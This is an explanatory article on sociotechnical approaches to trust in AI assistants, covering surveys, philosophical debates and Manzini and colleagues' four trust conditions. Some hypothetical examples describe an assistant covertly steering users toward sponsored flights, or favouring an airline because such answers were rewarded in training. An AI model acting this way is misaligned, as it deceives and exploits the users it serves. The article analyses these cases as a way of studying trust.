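# Sociotechnical approaches to AI trust: how users can judge whether trust in assistants is warranted

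## AI assistants and the problem of trusting them well

Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach to trust in artificial intelligence judge an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, including the companies that build and sell it, its users, and the authorities that can penalise those companies. The approach suits AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that people now use for questions, purchases and private troubles. Users cannot inspect how these programs work and usually know little about the companies behind them, but they still have to decide repeatedly whether to rely on the answers.

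### What an assistant is

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led from Google, define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for them, in one or more domains, in line with their expectations. Because the definition requires only that an assistant have this function, not that it perform it well, an assistant that books the wrong week is still an assistant. Calling a system an assistant therefore doesn't show that it deserves trust.

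A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages, which the user reads and compares. An assistant condenses the pages into one answer, and the user sees where they disagree only if she checks. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa originally only matched spoken requests to known kinds of commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song, and when no command fitted, the failure was usually obvious. Newer assistants run on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can serve many purposes without separate programming for each. Gabriel and colleagues date the first of these assistants to the second half of 2023.

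By late 2026, a typical assistant can handle requests that depend on earlier ones in the conversation. Depending on the product and its settings, it also remembers facts about the user between conversations. It can use tools to search the web, read a calendar, fill in a form or make a payment, and it can carry out many such actions in sequence while the user does something else. Its mistakes can therefore do harm without a person acting on them. For example, an assistant with access to a payment card can spend money based on its own wrong answer.

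An assistant's developer is the organisation that builds and offers it, or often two organisations that share this work. For example, a travel company may add its own name and instructions to a model that another firm trained, and the customer may never learn which firm that was.

### Trust, reliance and institutional confidence

Suppose a woman has to be at a hospital at seven in the morning for an operation. A friend has offered to drive her, and the road crosses a bridge.

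Suppose a friend has promised to drive a woman to surgery, and the route crosses a bridge. She relies on the bridge, which means she acts on the expectation that it will perform as predicted. Reliance doesn't depend on motives, and a bridge has none. She also trusts her friend to drive her. If he oversleeps, she loses her place on the surgeon's list, and she accepts that risk because she expects him to be able to drive and to want to keep his word. Trust means accepting vulnerability to another party in the expectation that the party is both able and suitably disposed to do the job. If the bridge is closed, she is stranded but has no grievance against it, as she would against a friend who forgot.

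A patient lets an anaesthetist she has never met put her to sleep. She has no opinion of the anaesthetist's character and hardly needs one, because she counts on medical schools, licensing boards, inspectors and courts to have kept out most of the incompetent and to punish the careless. This is institutional confidence, an assured reliance that rests on outside rules, checks and penalties rather than on beliefs about anyone's motives.

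Real cases mix the three. Her reliance on the bridge depends partly on confidence in whoever inspects it, and she may have come to trust the surgeon personally after two consultations. Assistants mix them too. A user can rely on an assistant, as on the bridge, for whatever it does predictably. Its conversational manner encourages the attitude she has towards her friend, although philosophers dispute whether software can have the dispositions that trust in the full sense requires. The developer does have aims, and can honour or exploit the user's dependence. Consumer law, data protection law and outside testing provide some of the backing that the hospital has, though much of it is new for assistants.

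Trust always involves a particular party and a particular task. Someone who says "I trust my friend" may trust him to drive but not to perform surgery. An assistant may be reliable at summarising an email but poor at calculating a drug dose. Its developer may protect card numbers carefully and still make money by steering users' purchases. A question about whether people trust AI therefore needs to specify whom they are trusting and for what task.

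### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust means trusting a party more than it deserves for a given task, and undertrust means trusting it less than it deserves. In familiar cases of overtrust, the user buys the wrong ticket, follows bad medical advice, or confides something to a company that will make use of it. With undertrust, she loses the help she turned down and the hours she spent redoing work that was right the first time. These losses are harder to see because nothing alerts her to a benefit she missed.

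A small calculation puts the two errors on one scale. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's choice is right, *L* the loss if the user accepts a wrong choice, and *c* the cost of checking it. Assume for simplicity that a check catches every error and that correcting one costs nothing more. Accepting without a check then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and checking costs *c*. The user does better to accept unchecked only when

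(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose that checking an assistant's answer takes $10 worth of a user's time, and that a bad airline ticket would cost her $200. She should skip the check only if the assistant is right more than 95% of the time. For a restaurant suggestion, where a poor choice costs $20, the threshold is 50%. Suppose also that the assistant is right 90% of the time on both tasks. If she accepts its flights unchecked, she loses $20 on average to save $10. If she checks its restaurant suggestions, she spends $10 to avoid an average loss of $2. A user who does both overtrusts the assistant on flights and undertrusts it on restaurants, even though it is equally accurate on each.

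She does not know *p*, which depends on more than the assistant's skill. An assistant that steers her towards a sponsor's flight has chosen wrongly for her, however well it searched. Real checks also miss some errors, so a check is worth less than the formula implies.

### What surveys measure

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use AI chatbots. In 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though the question was slightly different. About a quarter of adults now use them daily. In some of these uses, a bad answer could do real damage. The percentages below come from the detailed results in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

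| Purpose | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Confidence in the organisations that develop and regulate AI is low. Only 8% of adults have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 25% have some and 59% have not too much or none. For the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the shares are 5%, 20% and 67%, with the share who have not too much or no confidence up from 62% in 2024. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in a newer Pew survey, from November 2026, 33% of US adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group in the survey.

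Use is also rising outside the United States. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey in nine countries, from Argentina to Japan. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarizes it in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, which she edited from an AI draft. She reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier and 11% in 2024. Agents, the assistants that act as well as answer, are less widely used, and 67% of respondents had not used one in the past week.

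Some people use AI despite having little trust in it. In a poll for *The Economist* by YouGov (2026), also from February, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans must belong to both groups.

The two questions measure different things, so these people are not necessarily confused. A general attitude toward AI includes views on jobs, privacy, politics and recent news. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans said in June that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but they were not judging a particular answer. Reliance on a particular answer depends on the stakes, how easily the user can check it, and what other sources are available. Convenience also matters a good deal. In the nine-country survey, Abu-Fadel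 reports, 64% said they used AI because it gave faster or easier answers, and only 21% because it was more reliable than other sources.

One in five American adults asks chatbots for medical advice, yet in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. One plausible reason is that people have more control when they consult a chatbot themselves. Someone who asks about a rash can ignore the reply, but a patient has less say when a clinic uses AI for diagnosis.

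Even among people who use AI for news, reported trust varies widely between surveys. In the nine-country study, 72% of them trusted the answers they got. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article on another Reuters Institute survey from 2026, puts trust in AI-generated news at 44% among active users. The surveys differ in coverage and probably in wording, so the gap is hard to interpret on its own, but trusting "the answers I get" is also different from trusting "AI-generated news". The article also reports that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, which is closer to a measure of behaviour. People who say they distrust AI news may still not check its sources.

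People's trust in AI regulators may also have little to do with what those regulators have inspected or punished. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. People who viewed one of these powers favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Among Peruvians, for example, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to do so, against 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

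Surveys also cannot show whether people trust AI assistants too much or too little. Of the Americans who do not use chatbots, 45% cite distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. Whether they are prudent or missing something useful depends on how often the chatbots would have been right on the tasks they had in mind, which an opinion poll does not measure. Similarly, a researcher could not say whether the 72% who trust their AI news answers trust them too much without knowing which answers were correct.

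### Booking a flight

Flight booking is a good test case, and researchers have run experiments on it. A user in Chicago asks her assistant for a flight to Lisbon in the second week of May, under $900, with no short connections. A minute later, the assistant names one flight at $780 with a stop in Newark, calls it the best match, and asks for permission to pay.

She can see the price and the times, but not which flights the assistant passed over, whether it searched every airline, or whether it took "short" to mean under an hour or under two. She also can't see whether somebody pays the developer a commission on this sale, or where her passport number will go afterwards. Some of these gaps concern ability and others concern whose interests the choice serves, and they apply to the developer as much as to the assistant. The assistant's confident wording doesn't help her judge, because the same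 sentence could accompany a good choice or a bad one. She could repeat the whole search herself, but then she would be doing the job she wanted to hand over.

Two works from 2024 address how this user could judge whether to accept the assistant's choice. In April, Gabriel and colleagues published a chapter on trust that deals in part with keeping a user's trust well calibrated, meaning in line with what the assistant deserves. In June, Manzini and colleagues argued in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that justified trust depends on the competence and alignment of both the assistant and its developer. They looked for evidence of these in the assistant's design, the developer's practices and governance by third parties.

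## What it means for trust in an assistant to be justified

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) ties justified trust to the competence and alignment of an assistant and its developer. This assumes that a person can trust an assistant, which several philosophers deny. They hold that the user in Chicago can rely on her assistant to find a flight, much as she relies on a bridge, but that it makes no sense to say she trusts it. The dispute is partly about the word "trust", but it also affects what she should look for, because someone who merely relies on a thing needs to know how it behaves, while someone who trusts also has to consider what the other party is disposed to do for her.

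### The argument that trust in AI is a category error

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument that many of these philosophers share:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has suitable motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or honours moral obligations to her.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
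3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is right, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because software is not the kind of thing that can be either, the way a person can. Zanotti and colleagues report that Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

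Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by examining three accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have feelings, such as goodwill, and AI systems have none. Normative accounts require a party that others can hold responsible for its actions, which rules out software. AI systems do satisfy the rational account, on which trusting someone means estimating how likely they are to perform, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

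The philosopher Katherine Hawley gave an account of trust that doesn't depend on feelings. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis summarise her account and use it to argue against trusting voice assistants. For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to expect them to meet a commitment to do it, and they are trustworthy in that respect if they meet it. The friend who promised to drive the woman to hospital made such a commitment. A commitment can also be tacit or come with a role, so the woman's surgeon has one without having promised her anything. An assistant can print the words "I'll book it before the fare goes up", but Stamatiou and Karakonstantis hold that it only carries out human instructions and cannot have a real obligation to the user.

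They also use a test from another philosopher, Richard Holton, who holds that trust includes a readiness to feel betrayed. They mention an American couple who sued Google after its map app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. The couple blamed the company and not the app, which supports the sceptics' view. But because they did blame someone, their attitude was not quite the one people have towards a bridge.

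Few people in this debate dispute the second premise for present systems. Zanotti and colleagues assume that current machines do not have intentions or make moral judgements, but leave open whether future ones might. The first premise is more doubtful, and most replies deny it or work around it. Even a user who accepts the whole argument needs more than reliance in its plainest sense, which requires only predictable behaviour. An assistant that steered every booking to the same sponsor would be very predictable, but the user also wants it to serve her interests, whether or not she calls her attitude trust.

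### Replies to the argument

C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as a state of mind in which a person has stopped questioning whether something is doing its job. People can trust software in this sense even though it has no motives. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper, applies the idea to AI as a source of information and says that a user trusts a system about some domain if she does not question what it tells her about that domain. Zanotti and colleagues describe a similar view of medical AI held by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues. On Ferrario's view, a doctor at first relies on a system while revising her beliefs about its performance, and she comes to trust it when she stops monitoring it.

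This fits both the user in Chicago, who approves the $780 flight without opening another tab, and the woman who crosses the bridge without thinking about its bolts. So the sceptics could accept Nguyen's notion and reply that he has described a settled kind of reliance. The notion also leaves open when it is reasonable to stop questioning. *Caveat Usor* offers a partial answer, that users should stay vigilant, or ready to question the system again if signs of malfunction appear. They need not look for such signs, since that would already be questioning. But a vigilant user can react only to signs she can see. She could notice that the assistant had misread a date, because the wrong date would appear on the confirmation, but nothing on the screen would look odd if it had put a sponsor's flight first.

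Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, keep obligations but derive them from functions. As Choi summarizes their account in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, an AI system is trustworthy for a task if and only if it is obliged to complete the task and is strongly enough disposed to do so, and it has the obligation when the task is one of its functions. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains that design functions come from the designer's intentions, and etiological functions from a history of success. On the etiological view, a heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts that did so kept animals alive to reproduce. Goodwill can make a party more trustworthy, but Simion and Kelp do not require it.

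*Trustworthy AI*, a later reply to critics of this account, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has gone years without a safety test. The paper argues that anyone who ties trust to the possibility of betrayal has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken. This is weak evidence because, as Zanotti and colleagues point out, people use "trust" and "rely on" more or less interchangeably, and will say they trust their scales.

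Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks their account works well for systems that diagnose cancer, whose acquired function is to represent how things are. He doubts that it extends easily to systems with other kinds of function. His doubt may well apply to an assistant that pays for a flight, because such an assistant changes things as well as reporting them.

Commissions raise a further difficulty for Simion and Kelp's account. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend, although it is designed to favor flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access to her. If an assistant's functions depend on what its designer intended, then selling sponsored travel is one of this assistant's functions, and the more reliably it does so, the more trustworthy it is at that task. A defender of the account could reply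 that the user cares about a different task, finding the flight that suits her best. But if the designer never intended the assistant to do that, and it played no part in the product's success, then the assistant had no obligation to do it, and the account gives her no grounds for complaint. Justifying her complaint would require saying what the developer owed her.

Other authors therefore look to the people around the system. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to Simion and Kelp, makes trustworthy AI depend on both reliable technology and trustworthy agents. This reply is compatible with everything the sceptics claim about software. The user merely relies on the program, but through it she trusts the engineers and managers, who have motives and can make commitments. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) likewise classes trust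 that derives from the developer as trust between people by proxy. On this view, the couple with the rental car sued the right party, and the user with the sponsored flight has a complaint against whoever decided to sell the ranking.

Good people can still release a system that behaves in ways they never intended, so trust in them does not settle whether to accept a given flight. The requirement that the technology be reliable addresses this problem. A harder problem is that the user knows none of these people and may not even know which firm trained the model. If she has no beliefs about their motives or commitments, her attitude is closer to institutional confidence, like that of a patient towards an unfamiliar anaesthetist.

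Manzini and colleagues argue that the concept of trust can apply to people's dealings with AI systems because those dealings involve uncertainty, which is an essential part of trust. They accept that it may be a category error to trust an AI system for its supposed motives. But reliance, as the sceptics describe it, goes with regular and predictable behaviour, which AI systems often lack. The systems are complex and opaque, they learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, and they can act in ways that neither the user nor the developer wanted.

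Even if all trust involves uncertainty, not all dependence under uncertainty is trust. Suppose a man planning a picnic reads that the chance of rain is 20% and leaves his umbrella at home. He can't be sure of the outcome, the atmosphere is complex, and he knows nothing about the forecasting model, yet he seems only to rely on the forecast rather than trust it. If it rains, he has nobody to blame, because a 20% forecast allows for rain on one such day in five. Reliance doesn't require each outcome to be predictable, only that it rains about as often as forecast. Similarly, when a voice assistant mishears a command in a noisy room, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis regard this mainly as a problem of reliability.

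Manzini and colleagues could reply that a forecast does not act, whereas an assistant has some freedom in how it carries out a request. They mention this autonomy alongside opacity and complexity. This reply makes their argument stronger, but the argument then no longer rests on uncertainty alone. The man with the picnic is unsure only whether the forecast will turn out right. The user in Chicago is also unsure whether the assistant chose the flight to suit her or a sponsor. He would be in her position if he learned that a chain of beer gardens had paid the forecaster to predict sunshine, and he would then have someone to reproach. Her doubt can arise even if the assistant has no feelings and makes no promises, because its training and instructions may push its choices in a direction she doesn't want.

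Another argument comes from experience. Manzini and colleagues observe that people who know they are dealing with a machine can still feel that they trust it, which leaves them vulnerable if someone misuses that trust. Jacovi and colleagues reject the term "reliance" for AI because people attribute intentions to these systems. Both observations are good reasons to study trust in AI, but they do not show that trust is an appropriate attitude toward AI, since people can attribute intentions where there are none.

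Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust between people and trust in AI systems as two notions with a shared core, which seems workable. On this view, an assistant is suitably disposed if its choices tend to serve the user, and this assumes nothing about its inner life. Trust in a developer keeps its usual meaning, which involves motives and commitments. Readers who still object to the word "trust" can speak of relying on the assistant to act in the user's interest, and the user still needs to find out the same things.

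### Well-placed, justified and warranted trust

Trust in an assistant can be well placed in more than one sense, and researchers have not agreed on terms for them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered studies from 2012 to mid-2022. It found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and several terms that overlap with it, such as warranted trust and justified trust.

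Trust is well-placed when the trusted party is trustworthy for the task, whatever someone's reasons for trusting it.

Trust is justified when it is reasonable given the evidence a person has. Manzini and colleagues adopt this definition in a footnote. They think what ultimately matters is whether the trusted party is trustworthy, but people have to act on the evidence available to them. In their usage, justification also permits trust without requiring it. A user with good reasons to trust an assistant makes no error of reasoning if she prefers to search for flights herself, although she may lose some useful help.

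Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by what causes the trust. They argue that all human trust in AI is trust that a system will uphold some contract, stated or implied, and that this trust exists only where the user sees a risk. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can uphold that contract. "Find the cheapest flight that meets my conditions" is one contract and "keep my passport number from advertisers" is another, and a system may be able to uphold only one of them.

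A contract can be much narrower than overall accuracy. One of their examples is a system that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. Suppose such a system rates loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and an explanation of its workings reveals that it is right for 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed. A loan officer who learns this can trust it on salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy is 50%.

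A user's trust that a system will uphold a contract is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust. The test is whether the trust would change if someone altered the system's ability to uphold the contract. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two often occur together. But a user who trusts the system because of its interface would still trust it if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. Distrust can likewise be warranted if a system's actual failings cause it. Jacovi and colleagues consider such distrust desirable because few systems will be able to uphold every contract that matters.

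Jacovi and colleagues suggest that researchers could test this by measuring users' trust, handicapping the system or improving its predictions, and then measuring trust again. The more users' trust changed, the more warranted it was. Without such a measurement, the definition is rather loose, since a bad enough failure would shake almost anyone's trust, including that of the user who liked the interface. An experimenter has to decide how large a change in quality should be enough to affect users' trust.

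Warranted trust can have intrinsic or extrinsic causes. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system actually reached its decision and that reasoning matches her own idea of how to make such a decision. A patient may likewise trust a doctor more for citing respectable studies. The user in Chicago knows what she means by a short connection, so an accurate account of how the assistant filtered the flights could give her intrinsic trust. A user who has no idea how to do the task cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple and open the system is.

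Trust has an extrinsic cause when it comes from a system's observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For AI systems, Jacovi and colleagues list expert opinion, results in actual use and performance on test sets as sources of such trust. This trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. If testers tried a booking assistant only on direct domestic flights, its high score gives the user little reason to trust it with an international trip.

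Suppose a man chooses a booking assistant because he likes its logo, and the assistant happens to be excellent. His trust is well-placed but not justified, because he has no good reason for it. It is not warranted either, because he would have trusted a poor assistant with the same logo just as readily. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* contains similar cases, including a patient who trusts a good doctor only because the doctor is a distant friend of her sister-in-law. She comes to no harm, but the article argues that people who habitually trust in this way are likely to trust someone untrustworthy.

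Another user has read several favourable tests by independent reviewers and has made a dozen good bookings with her assistant. Last week its developer secretly began to sell places in the ranking. She has no evidence of this, so her trust is still justified, but it is no longer well-placed. It is also unwarranted, because the assistant got worse and her trust did not change. More care would hardly have helped, because she needed the developer to disclose the change or an outsider to discover it. Her trust is still much better supported than that of a user in the medical article who trusts a dangerous treatment system because a single recommendation agreed with the guidelines, which is too little evidence to justify trust in the next one.

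Suppose a small company's assistant is competent and works for its users, but the company has published nothing about it and nobody outside has tested it. Trust in this assistant would be well-placed but unjustified. A user who avoids the assistant reasons correctly, even though she misses out on a good one. Manzini and colleagues recognise that developers of trustworthy technology may fail to win users' trust, and suggest that documentation could help.

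After an update, trust can be well-placed and justified without being warranted. For example, a user may trust an assistant because of a thorough test that a magazine published in spring. In June the developer replaces the model with one that is just as good and doesn't announce it. Her trust is well-placed, and it is justified unless she has reason to suspect that the model has changed. But it is unwarranted, because she would have trusted the new model just as much if it had been worse. She could not discover this by rereading the test report.

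For some contracts, an ordinary user can meet all three standards. She might compare every tenth booking with the fares on airlines' own websites, and be ready to stop using the assistant if the results got worse. She then has good reasons for her trust, her trust responds to the assistant's quality, and it is well-placed as long as the assistant remains good. This method works for prices because she can see them, but it doesn't protect her if the assistant mishandles her passport number.

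Jacovi and colleagues do not extend warranted trust to developers. They consider it ill-defined for trust between people, because a capable and well-intentioned person may still let someone down by catching a cold. That is a good reason not to judge anyone by a single outcome, but it still makes sense to ask whether a company's conduct affects a user's trust in it. If the company began to sell her data, her trust would probably not fall in most cases, since she would be unlikely to hear of it.

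### The four conditions

Manzini and colleagues state four conditions for an assistant to be trustworthy. They call trust "justified" when these conditions hold, and here they use the word to mean that the trust is well-placed because the assistant is trustworthy.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | a.1: It has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do. | a.2: It is aligned with users' values and interests. |
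| **Developer** | b.1: It has the competence to build assistants with those capabilities. | b.2: It has the competence, motives and commitments to build assistants aligned with users' values and interests. |

Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant can meet the conditions in the top row only if its developer meets those in the bottom row. As a strict rule this is too strong, because a careless company can release a good assistant by luck. It is more plausible over months of use, during which the developer will change the model, connect it to new tools and decide what to do with the data it has stored. Having a good developer doesn't guarantee that an assistant is good, either. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a well-meaning developer who tunes a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss medical problems. The assistant's advice may sound convincing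 and still be unsafe.

A failure of any of the four conditions can produce a bad ticket. The assistant may misread the dates (a.1), or it may favour one airline because such answers earned good ratings in training (a.2). The developer may not know how to build a system that handles trips with several legs (b.1), or it may have sold the ranking (b.2), in which case a.2 fails as well. The user sees only the ticket, but the remedy depends on which condition failed. A more capable model would not fix a sold ranking, and may even be better at persuading users to buy the promoted tickets.

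The two columns overlap. Condition b.2 includes competence because a developer with good intentions may not know how to build a model that carries them out. "Supposed to" in a.1 is unclear because advertising can lead users to expect more than the developer tested. An explicit contract, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend, would help because users could hold the developer to a definite statement of what its assistant will do. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values should count in a.2 when a user's wishes would harm her or others.

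As written, b.1 and b.2 also concern only how assistants are built, but users give their passport numbers and card details to the developer too. Elsewhere in the paper, Manzini and colleagues argue that users may legitimately expect a developer to be competent to safeguard such information and not to use it in ways users do not endorse. Those expectations also belong in the bottom row.

The distinction between competence and alignment has a precedent in research on organisations. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a model of trust with three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability corresponds to competence, and Manzini and colleagues explain that their notion of alignment covers the other two. Benevolence is how far the trusted party's intentions and motives match those of the person trusting it. Integrity is how far that person believes it holds to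 principles she finds acceptable. Integrity in this model therefore depends partly on perception, whereas the four conditions concern what assistants and developers are actually like.

Benevolence and integrity can diverge in the company that develops an assistant, although it is convenient to merge them when judging the assistant itself, which has no intentions in the ordinary sense. A company that announces that it ranks flights by commission and keeps to its published terms in every detail has a good deal of integrity but, on this point, little benevolence. Another company's staff might sincerely want to help a customer, and send her medical details to an airline without asking her, so that a wheelchair will be waiting. They are benevolent but do not respect a principle that she may care about. Customers mainly need to know how the first company earns its money and whether the second keeps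 its promises.

### Whether evidence supports trust or replaces it

Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence that the four conditions hold, but they also say that the more evidence people have for their expectations, the less they need to trust. For this they cite Kerasidou's *Trust me, I'm a researcher!* (2016), which distinguishes trust from reliance and defends the view that goodwill is basic to trust. The two positions seem to be in tension, because if the framework worked perfectly, there would be no trust left for it to support.

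Some of the work they draw on accepts that result. *Trust and the Goldacre Review* (Graham, Milne and colleagues, 2022) discusses trusted research environments, the secure settings in which British health data projects let researchers analyse patient records. Its subtitle states that these "are not about trust". Manzini and colleagues similarly write that evidence and documentation can in certain cases largely replace direct trust in developers. They also describe an argument that people who cannot form beliefs about another party's motives should base the relationship on assurances and guarantees instead of trust, particularly where the two sides may have conflicting interests.

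The need for trust is different from the justification for it. A user who accepts an answer without evidence needs a great deal of trust but has no justification for it, while a user with proof that the answer is right needs no trust. Justified trust lies between these extremes, where the user has good reasons to believe the answer but no guarantee that it is right. Manzini and colleagues expect users of assistants to stay in this position, because documentation cannot remove all the uncertainty from using complex and partly autonomous systems.

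It also matters whether a measure informs the user about the assistant or protects her from its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, accepting flights unchecked cost her $20 on average, while a check cost $10. Suppose good test results raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 98%. A bad ticket costs her $200, so her expected loss falls to $4, and she can reasonably skip the check. If she has no test results but is sure of getting $150 back after a bad booking, a bad ticket costs her only $50. Her expected loss is then $5, and she can again skip the check. The test results give her a better reason to trust the assistant but leave $200 at stake, whereas the refund reduces her stake without giving her more reason to trust it.

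Penalties affect a developer's conduct without improving its motives. If a regulator fines companies that secretly sell places in their rankings, and catches enough of them, the user can expect an honest ranking even from managers who would otherwise cheat her. Her expectation then rests on the fines, which makes it a form of institutional confidence.

Most of the evidence about assistants concerns how they behave, and it can support trust in them, or what some prefer to call reliance. Most users cannot judge developers' motives, and outside rules and penalties can at best give them confidence in developers rather than trust. In this respect, users are more like a patient with an unfamiliar anaesthetist than a woman whose friend has promised to drive her.

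Institutional confidence requires institutions that people have reason to believe in. A user who accepts an expert's verdict on an assistant depends on the expert, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that whether the expert deserves trust is also a matter of trust between people. The Pew survey found that very few American adults have much confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If their doubts are justified, users cannot yet rely much on regulators instead of trusting developers, but if not, users already have some protection that they do not count on.

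Rules also cover only the situations their authors foresaw. The user in Chicago could have a refund right, a spending limit and an enforced ban on secret commissions, and she would still depend on her assistant to understand "short connections" as she meant it, on a route nobody had tested.

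## What a sociotechnical framework involves

Whether the user in Chicago gets a good flight depends on the model, how she words her request and reads the answer, what the developer earns from the sale, and what the law allows. This is a sociotechnical system, one whose results depend on a technology, its users and the institutions around it. A change in one part can alter the effect of the others. If the developer adds a one-tap payment button, the model is as accurate as before, but users may check fewer of its choices and buy more bad tickets.

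### From coal mines to language models

The sociotechnical idea comes from British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how he and his colleagues at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research, arrived at it in 1949. The newly nationalised mines had more machinery than before, but output had not risen to match, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Mechanisation had brought "longwall" working, in which many men each did a single task under supervision that Trist calls coercive.

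Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups of men on a new seam who exchanged roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and productivity was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual troubles. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article examined how a change of technology had broken up the miners' social structure. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well people and equipment fit each other, so engineers shouldn't design the equipment first and leave the people to adapt.

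One pit is weak evidence for this. Better roof control had allowed miners to work the new seam in shorter faces, so the seam differed from the rest of the pit in its technology as well as its organisation. The case does show that miners and managers could still choose how to organise the work after mechanisation.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues later studied pits in North West Durham, where in the usual longwall system machines did more of the preparation than of the coal extraction. They found that such uneven mechanisation tended to harm the social side of the work, which kept economic results below what managers expected. Something similar could happen to a user whose assistant drafts ten itineraries in a minute but who still checks them at her old speed.

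Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, which they call abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the property being studied, such as fairness, also depends on the surroundings. Their main example is software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing. Its maker may guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike, but a judge makes the decision. Suppose the software recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups. If the judge detains one in five of the defendants recommended for release in the second group, but otherwise follows the recommendations, the court releases 70% of the first group and 56% of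 the second, even though the guarantee about the software still holds.

Selbst and colleagues call this error the framing trap and describe four others. They wrote about fairness, but each trap has a counterpart in flight booking.

| Trap | Error | Counterpart in flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | Testing the assistant's choices but not what users do with them |
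| Portability | Assuming that what works in one setting will work in another | Treating a good record on domestic trips as proof for trips that need a visa |
| Formalism | Reducing a disputed idea to a formula | Defining the best flight as the cheapest |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people change their behaviour in response | Missing that airlines rewrite their listings to attract assistants |
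| Solutionism | Assuming that the remedy must be a technology | Refining the ranking when a ban on commissions would do more |

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applies the sociotechnical approach to testing AI systems that produce text, images or sound. It draws on a lesson from safety engineering, that checking each component separately misses failures that arise when components and people interact. The paper proposes three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluations test the system and its technical parts, human interaction evaluations examine what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluations look at its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

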